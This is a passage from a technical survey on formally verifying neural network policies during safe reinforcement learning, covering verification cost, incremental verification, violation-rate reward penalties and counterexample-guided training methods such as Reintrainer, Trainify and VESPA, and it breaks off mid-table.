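With input splitting, the computation needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving each of the Turtlebot3's 13 inputs once produces 8,192 regions, which a graphics processor can bound in a single batch. Halving each input twice produces 67 million regions, which would take more than 1,300 batches of 50,000. With only five inputs, the regions from halving each input three times still fit in one batch. These figures describe a bad case, because a verifier rarely has to split every input equally.

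To bound a neuron with linear relaxation, the verifier works backward through all the earlier layers, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of layer computations. The bounds also get looser with each layer, which leaves more neurons undecided (unstable).

Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. ReluSplitter, one of the 2026 benchmarks, rewrites networks to have more undecided neurons without changing the function they compute, which makes the same properties harder to verify.

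Width can have a similar effect. Ladner and colleagues describe results from running α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, with 10,000 properties per classifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. In one pair of networks, 6.58 percent of the checks timed out on the narrower network and 14.33 percent on the wider one. In another pair, trained against larger changes to the image, width made almost no difference.

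A few hard instances can use up most of the budget. If 14.33 percent of checks run for the full 1,000 seconds, they add 143 seconds to the average check. With a limit of 100 seconds, those same checks would add only about 14 seconds, although some checks that used to finish would now time out too. During training, a short limit is usually better because the policy will soon change anyway.

### Reusing earlier work

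Counterexamples are the easiest verification result to reuse. The program runs the current policy on an old counterexample, and if the policy still fails, the property is still violated. A proof cannot be rechecked this way because it depends on all the weights.

However, the splits behind a proof can still help. IVAN, the tool presented by Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, reuses them as follows:

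1. Verify the original network and record every split, along with how much it improved the bounds.
2. Remove the splits that helped little.
3. Begin the check of the updated network with the remaining regions, and compute new bounds for each.
4. Split further where necessary, favoring the neurons whose splits helped before.

IVAN remains sound and complete because it recomputes all the bounds, so unsuitable old splits can only waste time. In Ugare and colleagues' worked example, a check from scratch requires nine bounds, starting from the old regions requires five, and removing a poor split first reduces this to three.

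The savings depend on how much the weights have changed. When Ugare and colleagues rounded the weights of ACAS Xu networks to 16 bits, IVAN was 9.5 times as fast as verifying from scratch, and with 8 bits it was 3.1 times as fast. They also randomly changed every weight in five image classifiers. With changes of 2 percent, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as verifying from scratch. With 5 percent, it was slower on one network, and with 10 percent it was slower on four of the five.

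None of these tests used successive policies from a training run, so it is unclear how well the method would work during training. It is more promising between neighboring updates than between distant checkpoints. Before relying on it, a developer can measure how far the weights typically move between checks.

Another approach is to prove the property for a range of weights. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) replaces each weight with an interval, so that one proof covers every network whose weights stay inside the intervals. If b in the toy policy can range from 0.25 to 0.35, the smallest margin is 0.05 and the proof holds. Widening the range to 0.15 to 0.45 lowers the smallest margin to −0.05, and the proof fails. The guarantee ends as soon as any weight leaves its interval. With hundreds of weights changing at every update, this may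 happen quickly if the intervals are narrow enough for the proof to succeed.

Other methods reuse work between several checks of the same policy. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores combinations of on and off neurons that the verifier has found to be impossible. These combinations remain impossible when the same network is checked on any smaller box inside the original one, and reusing them made checks up to 1.9 times as fast.

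The rules may no longer hold after a weight update. In the toy policy, g − d cannot be positive while g is negative, because d is never negative. If an update adds a bias of 0.05 to the first neuron, its input becomes g − d + 0.05, which can be positive while g is negative, as at d = 0 and g = −0.02. A verifier that kept the old rule would skip the region where this happens and could declare a false property proved.

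A verifier can also store a proof from the middle of the network onward. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, study templates, which are boxes of hidden-layer values for which the verifier has already proved the postcondition. If the values for a new query fit inside a template after layer k, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. For a network with L layers, their cost model gives

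speedup = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L)

where ρ is the share of queries that fit a template and c is the overhead of building and comparing templates, as a fraction of the normal running time. Take seven layers, a template after the third and an overhead of 10 percent. If half the queries fit, verification is about 1.23 times as fast. If only a tenth fit, it is about 4 percent slower.

Undecided neurons limit this method too. A template must be wide enough to contain every query it is used for, so if different queries leave different neurons undecided, the template becomes too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues built a tool that predicts the match rate from a few queries and drops templates when they are unlikely to help. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as an existing template method, a gain too small to change a training schedule.

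### Choosing a policy that is cheaper to verify

The simplest way to reduce the work of verification is to use a smaller network, such as the navigation policy with 32 hidden units. Pruning, which removes weights or neurons after training, also helps. Neither weakens the guarantee, but the developer must verify the pruned network rather than the original and check that its reward is still acceptable.

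Training can also reduce the number of undecided neurons, for example by adding a penalty of min(u, −l) to the loss for each neuron whose input limits satisfy l < 0 < u. This penalty is the smallest change to either limit that would settle the neuron. It doesn't change the guarantee, but too strong a penalty can leave the network almost linear on the box and reduce its reward. Certified training can also make later proofs easier, although the six image classifiers were trained that way and still had timeout rates of up to 14.33 percent.

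Binarised networks restrict most weights and activations to +1 or −1, which simplifies the problem for exact solvers. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Deep Binary Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Verification*, trained such policies on seven Atari games. They started from a deep Q-network, which predicts each action's return and selects the action with the highest prediction.

Binarising the network directly cut its average score in Breakout from 163 to 2.8. Lazarus and Kochenderfer then kept a full-precision copy of the network to compute the training targets, which raised the score to 67. Adding two convolutional layers raised it to 156. The larger binarised network came within 6 percent of the original network's score in all seven games and used about 21 times less memory than the original.

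Binarisation does not weaken an exact proof, but it makes bounding methods very loose. The activation jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, so a neuron whose input could have either sign can take either extreme value. For a policy with only a few dozen ReLUs, binarising would complicate training for little gain.

### Matching the method to the signal

The frequencies below are starting points for a run like the one in the illustration, and a developer should adjust them after timing a few checks on the actual policy.

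| Signal wanted | Affordable method | How often | What it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty for risky behavior | Sampled violation rate, 10,000 points | Once per update and property, or at each new generated box | That small failing regions are absent |
| Failing states to train on | Random points and gradient search | Every few updates | That no failures exist when it finds none |
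| A bound to include in the loss | One bounding pass, with fixed splits if needed | At each gradient step that uses it | That an "unknown" policy is unsafe |
| A map of the failing regions | ε-ProVe or PREMAP | At about ten checkpoints | Full coverage; with ε-ProVe, also certainty about each region |
| A verdict for comparing checkpoints | Branch and bound with a short time limit | Once per epoch | A verdict on every property, or on policies in between |
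| Proof for the finished policy | Complete verifier with a long time limit | Once, on the final network | Anything about later versions |

A rising share of timeouts is a sign that the method no longer suits the policy, and it can make the policy look safer than it is. Suppose 100 checks give 60 proofs, 20 violations and 20 timeouts, and 100 checks in a later round give 40 proofs, 10 violations and 50 timeouts. Violations fall from 25 to 20 percent of the decided checks. But any check that timed out could be a violation, so the true share was between 20 and 40 percent at first and is now between 10 and 60 percent, which is too wide a range to show whether the policy has improved.

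A verification result may also apply to an older policy than the one currently being trained. To catch this, the program should store the update number with every result and ignore proofs about earlier policies. If the queue of policies to check keeps growing, the verifier should skip to the newest one.

If the sampled violation rate stays at 0 while a verifier keeps finding counterexamples at checkpoints, the remaining failures are in regions too small for sampling to find. Sampling more points may help, but gradient search or a verifier is usually a better use of the time. An occasional check from scratch shows whether incremental verification still saves time. If the check from scratch is faster, the weights have changed too much for the old splits to be useful.

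## Penalising the reward by the measured violation

The simplest way to use the violation rate in training is to subtract it from the reward. The learning algorithm can stay as it is, because PPO maximises whatever reward it receives. Marchesini and colleagues write the objective as

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) − Z ]

where Z can be any penalty, including an indicator cost. For the violation penalty, Z is the sampled violation rate in a region that contains the robot's current state. In practice, the training program subtracts Z from the reward of the step at which it measured it.

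### The algorithm

To compute the penalty, the program takes the current network, the robot's state s, the list of properties and a number of points m:

1. Extend the network with the layer that compares the forbidden action's score with the others.
2. Select the properties whose preconditions contain s.
3. Draw m random points from the precondition of each selected property.
4. Run the extended network on all the points and count those where the policy would choose the forbidden action.
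5. Divide the count by m times the number of selected properties.

The penalty lies between 0 and 1. In the navigation tasks, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so a single step with a violation rate of 100 percent cancels that reward.

Step 5 averages the violation rates over the properties that apply, which can lower the penalty in corners. Suppose a policy violates the front property on 60 percent of its box and never violates the left one. In front of a plain wall, where only the front property applies, the penalty is 0.6. In a corner, where both apply, it drops to 0.3, although the policy is no safer there. Adding the rates instead of averaging them would avoid this.

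### What it adds to a collision cost

Two versions of the toy policy, one with b = 0.05 and one with b = 0.15, both drive forward at d = 0.18, g = 0.5. If they hit the obstacle, an indicator cost penalises them equally. The violation penalty is 0.356 for the first and 0.106 for the second, because it also counts what each policy would do at nearby states that the robot has not visited. This penalty can also apply before any collision, as soon as the robot enters a precondition.

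That second benefit depends on when the program runs the check. The 2023 algorithm runs it whenever the state lies in a precondition. *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the same group's work, describes the check as running after each collision. In that version the robot receives a penalty only after it crashes, and the nearby states affect only the size of the penalty. Scaling the penalty is still useful when a policy has several faults, because a collision to the front is penalised six times as heavily as one to the left if the violation rates are 60 and 10 percent.

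### The gradient

An ordinary reward does not depend on the policy's weights θ, but the violation penalty does. To see what follows from this, write the expected penalised return as a sum over trajectories τ, each weighted by its probability:

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) · G_θ(τ), with G_θ(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ − Z_θ(sₜ))

Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two terms. The gradient of p_θ is p_θ times the gradient of its logarithm, and the environment's own transition probabilities drop out because they do not depend on θ. This leaves

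∇J = E[ G_θ(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ] − E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇Z_θ(sₜ) ]

The first term is the usual policy gradient, with penalised rewards in place of plain ones. It makes an action less likely if large penalties tend to follow it. The second term, the direct term, describes how changing the weights would change the violation rate at the states the robot visits.

In the toy policy the exact violation rate for b between 0 and 0.2 is

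v(b) = (1 − b)(0.2 − b)/0.4

and its slope is 5b − 3. At b = 0.1 the slope is −2.5, so raising b by 0.01 lowers the rate from 22.5 to about 20 percent. A learner that knew this slope would have a strong reason to raise b.

But the program only counts failing points. A point (d, g) fails when b is at most min(max(g, 0), d), so each point has its own threshold. Suppose four points have thresholds of 0, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.15. For any b above 0.08 and up to 0.15, exactly one point fails, so the sampled rate stays at 25 percent while the exact rate falls from 27.6 to 10.6 percent. The sampled rate is flat except for jumps at the thresholds, so automatic differentiation returns a slope of 0. Drawing more points makes the jumps smaller, but the slope between them is still 0. PPO would omit the direct term anyway, because it treats rewards as fixed numbers.

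A one-step example shows how much this can lose. Suppose the robot has b = 0.1 and stands at d = 0.15, g = 0.5. Turning takes it out of the box, and driving forward keeps it there for one more step. During training the policy samples its actions, and if it turns the two scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function, it drives forward with probability p ≈ 0.51. Ignoring the discount, the expected penalty at the next step is p·v, and its slope in b is

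p′v + pv′ ≈ −0.25 × 0.225 − 0.51 × 2.5 ≈ −0.06 − 1.28

PPO learns only from the −0.06, about 4 percent of the total. The penalty at the current step does not affect the policy update, because it is the same whichever action the robot takes.

The penalty therefore works mainly by discouraging actions that lead the robot into a precondition or keep it there. The violation rate falls as a side effect if the weight changes that make the robot turn at one state also make it turn at neighboring states. This happens in the toy policy because all states share the bias b, but in a larger network it depends on how well the network generalises.

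A training program could recover the direct term by changing each weight slightly and counting again, but this would take thousands of counts per property even for a small policy. It could also replace the count with a smooth function of the margin, or with the verifier's differentiable bounds.

Marchesini and colleagues point out that, unlike Lagrangian PPO, their method needs no separate critic for costs. However, the ordinary critic is harder to train, because the penalty for the same state can change after each update. Algorithms that learn from stored experience would also have to recompute each stored penalty before reusing it, since it was calculated for an older policy.

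### Results from 2023

Marchesini and colleagues trained the Turtlebot3 in simulated 4-by-4-meter rooms, with random goals and a limit of 500 steps per episode. Some rooms had fixed obstacles and others had moving ones. In the main experiments, the robot's laser could detect the obstacles, but they were not solid, so the robot could take a shortcut through them. Each contact counted as a collision, which made the conflict between reward and safety explicit.

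They ran each method ten times. To make the comparison with Lagrangian PPO fair, they set its cost threshold to the average cost of the policies trained with the collision penalty. They then took the best policy from each run and tested it in a larger room that none of the policies had seen:

| Method | Goals reached | Cost (collisions) | Collisions per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.0 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 4.8 | 5.2 |
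| PPO with collision penalty | 6.4 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 8.3 | 4.0 |
| PPO with violation penalty | 7.7 ± 0.2 | 17.9 ± 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 18.2 ± 2.5 | 7.3 |

The violation penalty led to fewer collisions and more goals than the collision penalty. With ten runs per method, the difference in collisions is almost three standard errors and the difference in goals is a little over two, so neither is likely to be due to chance. Lagrangian PPO had about as many collisions as the violation penalty but reached only a third as many goals. Even the best method collided more than twice for every goal it reached, so none of these policies was safe.

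The verified results at the end of training show a much smaller advantage. Marchesini and colleagues used ProVe to measure the violation rates of the final policies on the three navigation properties. The table adds up the three rates:

| Training room | PPO | Collision penalty | Violation penalty | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacles | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Moving obstacles | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

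Marchesini and colleagues give no unit for their numbers, but the CROP study reports similar ones as percentages. With fixed obstacles, the sum was only 8 percent lower with the violation penalty than with the collision penalty. With moving obstacles it was 30 percent lower, but most of the reduction came from the front property, where the rate was 0.22 ± 0.15 with the violation penalty and 0.32 ± 0.23 with the collision penalty. That difference is only slightly larger than its standard error. Lagrangian PPO had the lowest rate on this property, 0.08 ± 0.07, but it did not learn to navigate well in the room with moving obstacles.

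Two further experiments tested how much the method depends on well-designed properties. In the first, Marchesini and colleagues replaced the hand-shaped boxes with boxes of the same width in every input. The hand-shaped boxes, which allow any goal position, gave better results, but the uniform boxes still beat the collision penalty. In the second, which used a simulated drone, they wrote no properties and relied on those the program generated around unsafe states. Over ten runs, the violation penalty gave the best trade-off between reward and cost, while Lagrangian PPO did not reliably stay below its cost threshold of 20.

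### A conflicting result from the same group

The CROP study, also from 2023, tested the violation penalty again, with 21 laser readings around the whole robot instead of 11. Marzari and colleagues trained one set of policies with hand-written properties and another with properties that CROP collected during training. They again used ten runs per method and a test room that the policies had not seen. The last two columns give the sum of the verified violation rates on five hand-written properties, in percent:

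| Method | Goals reached | Collisions | Verified sum, fixed obstacles | Verified sum, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | 8.4 ± 1.5 | 2.4 ± 0.5 | 2.58 | 2.17 |
| Violation penalty, hand-written properties | 8.2 ± 0.6 | 84.9 ± 28.6 | 1.89 | 1.83 |
| Violation penalty, CROP | 8.8 ± 0.8 | 1.8 ± 0.9 | 1.74 | 1.66 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 4.0 ± 0.9 | 2.1 ± 1.6 | 2.22 | 2.03 |

With hand-written properties, the violation penalty led to 35 times as many collisions as the simple collision penalty, the reverse of the earlier result. A likely reason is that these policies had only the hand-written list. In the earlier study, the program generated an extra property at each unsafe state, so every collision carried some penalty. Without those extra properties, a collision outside all the boxes goes unpenalised. If this explanation is right, a developer should keep a plain collision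 penalty alongside the violation penalty.

The same policies had lower verified violation rates than those trained with the collision penalty. So a lower violation rate on a fixed list of properties does not guarantee fewer accidents, even when the policies share the same architecture and training rooms.

CROP did slightly better than the collision penalty, with 1.8 collisions against 2.4, but the results varied too much across runs to be confident in that difference. Some of its other gains sound larger than they are. For example, Marzari and colleagues equate a reduction of 5.87 percentage points in the violation rate with 11,740 fewer collisions. That number is 5.87 percent of 200,000 randomly sampled inputs, so it means the network would choose a forbidden action at 11,740 fewer of those inputs, not that the robot crashed 11,740 fewer times.

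### The 2025 version

In a September 2025 journal article, Marzari and colleagues combine the violation penalty with properties collected during training. They report that in experiments on standard benchmarks and real robots, the penalty reduced the number of unsafe states the agents encountered and improved performance compared with existing methods.

The article's statistical guarantee applies to the sampled rate, not the trained policy. It limits the error in one penalty for one version of the policy, and the policy changes at the next update. For training, it probably matters more that the estimate is right on average, because PPO averages over thousands of steps. Random errors in individual penalties largely cancel out, but a consistent bias does not.

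The comparisons have also broadened. In their 2025 summary, Marzari and colleagues plot CROP against four alternatives over 600,000 steps of navigation. Two are the collision penalty and Lagrangian PPO. The third, reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), adjusts the weight of a penalty during training. The fourth, P3O, is designed to replace a constrained problem with an equivalent unconstrained one (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022, *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

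Marzari and colleagues report significant safety improvements across hundreds of random seeds in navigation, locomotion and power network tasks. They pool results for the violation penalty with results for a different method, which restarts training episodes in unsafe regions, so the pooled results do not show how much the penalty contributes by itself.

### Reintrainer: penalties from how far a property is missed

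A violation rate measures how often the policy fails in a box, but not how badly. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) presents Reintrainer, which uses distances instead. Reintrainer trains the policy for several epochs with an adjusted reward, verifies the properties, and uses the results to adjust the reward again. It repeats these steps until training has converged and the verifier has proved every property.

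If a property fails, Reintrainer varies one number in it, using binary search to find the strictest weaker version that the verifier can prove. Suppose an output should stay above 0, but the verifier can prove only that it stays above −5. The gap is 5, and it shrinks to 2 if a later policy provably stays above −2. In the toy policy with b = 0.1, the property should hold for distances up to 0.2 but holds only below 0.1, so the gap is 0.1. Finding this gap to a precision of 0.001 takes about ten proofs.

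The gap sets the overall strength of the adjustment. The size at a particular step depends on how deep inside the precondition the state lies. For input j with value x, lower limit l and a middle point c, the depth is

depthⱼ = (x − l)/(c − l)

on the lower side, with the matching formula on the upper side. It is 0 at either edge of the interval and 1 at the middle point. Reintrainer then combines the depths of all the inputs into one distance:

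distance = √(Σ ρⱼ · depthⱼ²) / Σ ρⱼ

The weight ρⱼ, which Yang and colleagues call the density, measures how much the network's output changes when input j moves slightly inward from the edge. Inputs that strongly affect the decision therefore get more weight. The densities also determine the middle point, which lies halfway between the limits if both edges have the same density.

The depth formula suits some properties better than others. In the toy box, d runs from 0 to 0.2, and with equal densities the middle point is 0.1. A robot at d = 0.01 is about to hit the obstacle, but its depth is only 0.1, the same as at d = 0.19. The formula gives a low depth near either edge of the interval, because a robot there is usually about to leave the unsafe region, but at d = 0 the robot touches the obstacle. A designer can correct this by writing the interval as [−0.2, 0.2], which moves the middle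 point to 0 and raises the depth at d = 0.01 to 0.95.

Finally, Reintrainer multiplies the distance by the strength to get the reward adjustment, which is negative if the action violates the property and positive if it satisfies it. For properties that span several steps, it passes part of the adjustment back to earlier steps, since the mistake may have come before the violation.

Yang and colleagues compared Reintrainer with ordinary training on six control tasks, using two network sizes for the last one. The rewards are averages over 100 test episodes:

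| Task | Ordinary training | Property proved? | Reintrainer | Property proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −103.8 ± 9.4 | No | −101.9 ± 7.4 | Yes |
| Cartpole | 500 | No | 500 | Yes |
| Pendulum | −142.9 ± 86.2 | Yes | −132.9 ± 85.8 | Yes |
| B1 | −122.0 | Yes | −119.1 ± 1.0 | Yes |
| B2 | −20.9 ± 0.9 | Yes | −20.8 ± 1.0 | Yes |
| Tora, both networks | −50 | No | −50 | Yes |

Reintrainer satisfied the property in all six tasks. Ordinary training failed in three of them, and Trainify, an earlier method that uses counterexamples to refine how it divides up the state space, failed in the same three. The rewards do not support Yang and colleagues' claim that Reintrainer significantly outperforms the alternatives in all cases, because Cartpole and Tora are ties and, apart from B1, the other differences are small compared with the variation between episodes. Reintrainer may also have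 satisfied the property more often partly because it keeps training until the verifier succeeds. A simple control would be to train normally, verify every checkpoint, and keep the first good policy that passes.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that verification is slow and that adjusting the reward may not be enough for more complicated properties. For properties over several steps, their verifier also needs a model of the environment and cannot handle randomness directly.

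### Does the penalty change which policy is best?

Any penalty can change the optimal policy. For navigation this is intended, because the shortest path to the goal may run through an obstacle when the obstacles are not solid. Marchesini and colleagues say that penalties can leave the optimal policy unchanged, but add in a footnote that this does not hold for navigation.

If a policy earns the highest possible return and has a violation rate of 0 wherever the program measures it, the policy is still optimal after the violation penalty is added. It incurs no penalty, so its penalised return equals its plain return. Any other policy has a plain return that is no higher, and a penalty can only lower it.

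Before training reaches such a policy, the penalty may teach the robot to avoid walls altogether, including those it has to pass. A robot with a violation rate of 10 percent loses 0.1 at every step it spends inside the box, even if it takes the right action each time. After 20 steps beside a wall, it has lost 2, twice the reward for reaching the goal.

Yang and colleagues claim that their adjustment never changes the optimal policy. They rely on a 1999 theorem about adjustments of the form γψ(s′) − ψ(s), where ψ is any function of the state and s′ is the next state. Along a trajectory, each ψ term cancels with the one from the next step. Only −ψ(s₀) remains, which does not depend on the policy.

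But Reintrainer's adjustment has this form only approximately. The proof drops the part that comes from later steps, and it treats the adjustment as a function of the state alone, although the adjustment's sign depends on whether the action violated the property. If the adjustment preserved the optimal policies exactly, it could lead to a safe policy only when at least one optimal policy satisfies the property. This was the case in Cartpole, where both methods reached the maximum score of 500 but only one satisfied the property.

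### Choosing the weight

The penalty also needs a weight w relative to the reward. Suppose the toy robot's return is 1 − b, so that a larger bias costs some reward. The penalised return is then

1 − b − w·v(b)

and its slope for b between 0 and 0.2 is −1 + w(3 − 5b). If w is a third or less, the best choice is b = 0 and the policy violates the property on half the box. At w = 0.4 the best choice is b = 0.1, with a violation rate of 22.5 percent. From w = 0.5 upward it is b = 0.2, with a rate of 0. A small change in the weight therefore makes the difference between a very unsafe policy and one with no measurable violations.

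Even a very large penalty weight does not make the property provable here. The optimum stays at exactly b = 0.2, because a higher bias lowers the reward and the violation rate is already 0. But at d = 0.2, g = 0.5 the margin is 0, so the property fails. The failures lie on an edge of the box, which has no area, so they add nothing to the violation rate. A verifier can still return one of these points as a counterexample. Counting a point as failing unless its margin exceeds some small δ fixes this by moving the optimum to b = 0.2 + δ, where the original property holds.

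Marchesini and colleagues compare the violation rate to a Lagrange multiplier that needs no extra training, since the penalty adapts to the policy. However, a Lagrange multiplier keeps growing as long as the policy exceeds its threshold, while the violation penalty shrinks as the policy improves. At a violation rate of 1 percent, the penalty is only 0.01 per step, so it is weakest when few failures remain.

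An adjustable weight that rises whenever the measured rate is above a target would combine the two. RCPO already does this for ordinary costs, and the ICLR blog post *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an independent implementation of it in PPO. Marchesini and colleagues also mention experiments that vary the weight of the violation penalty over training.

### How far others have confirmed the gains

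The evidence for the sampled violation penalty comes almost entirely from one group. Marchesini, Marzari and Farinelli co-wrote both 2023 studies and the 2025 article. The University of Verona's record of the 2025 article lists one citation in Scopus, a database of academic literature, which is not unusual for such a recent publication. Reintrainer, from a different group, supports the broader idea of adjusting rewards with verification results, but it uses a different penalty and does not include a comparison with the sampled rate.

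The comparisons so far also don't show which part of the method helps. In the 2023 algorithm, the violation penalty, unlike the collision penalty, can arrive before a collision, and its size depends on the policy's behavior at nearby states. A fixed penalty for every step spent inside a precondition could also arrive before a collision, but its size wouldn't depend on that behavior, so it would need no sampling. If it worked equally well, the gains would come from penalizing the robot earlier, and measuring the violation rate would be unnecessary.

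## Training more on the states where the policy fails

A developer can also change which states the agent trains on, without changing the reward. This matters most for rare failures, because an agent that starts every episode in an ordinary state may almost never encounter them. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, a Cartpole policy with near-perfect scores that failed within 200 steps from only 12 of 100 million random starting states. Ordinary training would start in such a state about once every eight million episodes. If a verifier finds these states, the developer can start half of all episodes there.

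In principle, adding new starting states does not change which policy is best, although adding a penalty can. A Markov decision process normally has a policy that earns the highest possible return from every state, so that policy stays optimal wherever episodes begin. But a small network may not be able to represent this policy, and then extra training near walls can reduce performance elsewhere.

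The reward or a separate cost function must already penalize the failure. In a simulator where obstacles are not solid and touching them is not penalized, an agent that starts in front of an obstacle learns to drive through it. More training from such states would make the policy less safe.

### The counterexample loop

Most methods of this kind follow the same steps:

1. Train the policy for a while.
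2. Verify the property, or search for inputs that break it.
3. If the verifier proves the property, stop.
4. Otherwise, add what failed to the training material and keep the failures from earlier rounds.
5. Train again and return to step 2.

Computer scientists call this counterexample-guided synthesis. The methods differ mostly in step 4. Some add failing points to a dataset, some start episodes in failing regions, and one splits those regions so that the policy can act differently in each part.

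### Counterexamples to a barrier certificate

Deshmukh, Kapinski and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Neural Network Controllers for Dynamical Systems with Safety Guarantees*, used the loop on systems with known equations of motion. Their safety argument is a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that is negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. The certificate also requires that

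dB/dt < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

so B is falling whenever it reaches 0, and no trajectory can cross from the negative side to the positive side. This reduces a closed-loop property to a condition on individual states, which a solver can check.

They fix B before training, after checking that some control action can satisfy the condition everywhere on the boundary. An optimizer then looks for network weights that minimise the worst cost over a list of starting states. The cost includes a penalty, for example

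(1 + max(0, dB/dt))^(2ℓ) − 1

which is 0 when B is not rising and grows steeply when it is, with a whole number ℓ that sets the steepness. So this early method changes the cost as well as the training states. After each round, the solver dReal searches for a boundary state that breaks the condition, and the program adds that state to the list.

The optimizer minimises the worst cost on the whole list of counterexamples, so old ones continue to influence training. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that the controller does not become less safe from one round to the next, but this is true at most for the states on the list, and only if the optimizer succeeds there. The controller can still become less safe between those states.

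The loop took two to four rounds for a car with two state variables, and 35 to 47 rounds for two systems with three. The networks had at most 161 weights and biases. The method could not verify a controller for a pole on a moving cart, which has four state variables. Deshmukh and colleagues attribute this to the solver, dReal, whose running time grows exponentially with the number of state variables. However, in their timings for one of the three-variable systems, the optimizer took roughly four to eight times as long as dReal.

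### Trainify: splitting the states that fail

Trainify, a tool from 2022, divides the state space into boxes and trains the network on the boxes instead of on exact states. The network receives the lower and upper limits of the box for each state variable, so a system with n state variables needs 2n inputs. The network therefore chooses the same action for every state in a box.

This makes verification much simpler. The program runs the network once per box, then bounds the states that the chosen action can lead to from that box. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, a box might cover positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02. The next position lies between 0 and 0.22, and the program records a transition to every box that overlaps the possible next states. These transitions form a finite graph. A model checker, which tests statements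 about all paths through a graph, can then verify closed-loop properties such as "the car always reaches the hilltop eventually".

If a property fails, the model checker returns the boxes where it fails. A single action may not suit every state in such a box, so Trainify cuts the box in half and continues training. It cuts only along the variables that appear in the property, because cutting along all n variables would turn each box into 2ⁿ boxes. Some failures are false alarms, since the bounds on the dynamics can include states that the real system never reaches. Trainify splits those boxes anyway, which adds rounds of training but doesn't affect soundness.

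In tests on Mountain Car, Pendulum, Cartpole, B1, B2 and Tora, Trainify ended with a proof for all 16 combinations of network and property. For policies trained in the ordinary way, another verifier, Verisig 2.0, proved the property in eight cases. This comparison overstates Trainify's advantage, because Verisig does not support the properties in six of the remaining cases and returned "unknown" in the other two. The simulations are better evidence. In them, the ordinary policies broke the property in three of the 16 cases and Trainify's policies in none.

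This safety reduced reward only slightly. Over ten combinations of task and network, Trainify's average reward was higher in four, equal in four and lower in two. Larger networks also barely slowed Trainify's verification. Doubling the width of the network for Tora raised its verification time from 1,132 to 1,242 seconds, while Verisig's rose from 1,271 to 6,829.

The main limit is that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as it does when a verifier splits boxes. Trainify's success on the six tasks may also not be robust, since it failed on three of them in Yang and colleagues' later comparison with Reintrainer.

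### Searching by gradient before calling the solver

Solver calls are slow, so recent methods leave them until last. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) train a controller together with a Lyapunov function. To show that the system settles at the target state, this function must be 0 there, positive everywhere else, and decrease along every trajectory. The loss measures how far the function is from meeting these conditions at a set of sampled states.

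Each round of training starts with a search for states with a high loss, and the failing ones are added to the training set. The search can use projected gradient descent, a network that generates candidate states, or a particle swarm, which needs no gradient and so can keep moving where the loss is flat. The solver dReal is called only when these searches find nothing. If it returns a small box where the conditions may fail, points are sampled around the box, and those that do fail are used for training.

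With this method, Hu and colleagues stabilised models of the chaotic Lorenz system and of a magnetically levitated iron ball, but part of the guarantee is weaker than a proof. The solver cannot decide the conditions right next to the target, where both approach equality, so they analyse a small region around it separately. That analysis needs an upper bound on the curvature of the dynamics, and they use the largest value among sampled points, which is not a proven bound. The Lorenz result has plenty of room for error, because the region has a radius of 0.1 and the analysis allows up to 0.83. The iron ball result has less room, with a radius of 0.04 and a limit of 0.062.

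*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) uses gradient search during training and runs α,β-CROWN only afterwards. It keeps the worst points in a ranked buffer and trains on them repeatedly, because uniform samples can miss thin failing regions. It trains a controller to balance a pendulum despite disturbances and tries to certify as large a set of states as possible.

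The certified area was 78 times as large as with an older method based on linear matrix inequalities. Most of that gain came from more precise analysis rather than from training on counterexamples. Before any training, α,β-CROWN certified an area 51 times as large as the older method did for the same controller. Training then increased the area from 8.2 to 12.5, or by 52 percent. Gradient search found no failures in an area of 13.1, and α,β-CROWN could prove 12.5 of that, which suggests that gradient search is a good substitute for the verifier during training. Training took six minutes and verification took 26.

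These two methods compute a loss directly from a model of the system, so they don't need rewards or episodes. In reinforcement learning, the usual way to train on a failing state is to start an episode there or shortly before it.

### VESPA: restarting from verified failures

VESPA does this with the output of a verifier. Its policies are decision trees, which choose an action through a series of threshold tests such as "is the angle below 0.1?". Each leaf of the tree covers a box of states and assigns one action to it. The loop runs as follows:

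1. Divide the set of starting states among the leaves, apply each leaf's action to its part, and bound the resulting states. Repeat for up to 200 steps or until some states violate the property.
2. Trace the violating states back through the recorded actions, by 10 steps in Cartpole and up to 200 in Mountain Car. At the violation itself it is too late to recover.
3. Fine-tune the policy with PPO. Half of the episodes start in the traced regions and half in ordinary states, so that the policy does not forget what it has learned.
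4. Verify the new policy, and discard it if the result is worse than before.

König and colleagues also ran the same loop with ordinary starting states only. This control shows how much the counterexamples themselves contribute:

| Measure | Before | Loop without counterexamples | VESPA |
|---|---|---|---|
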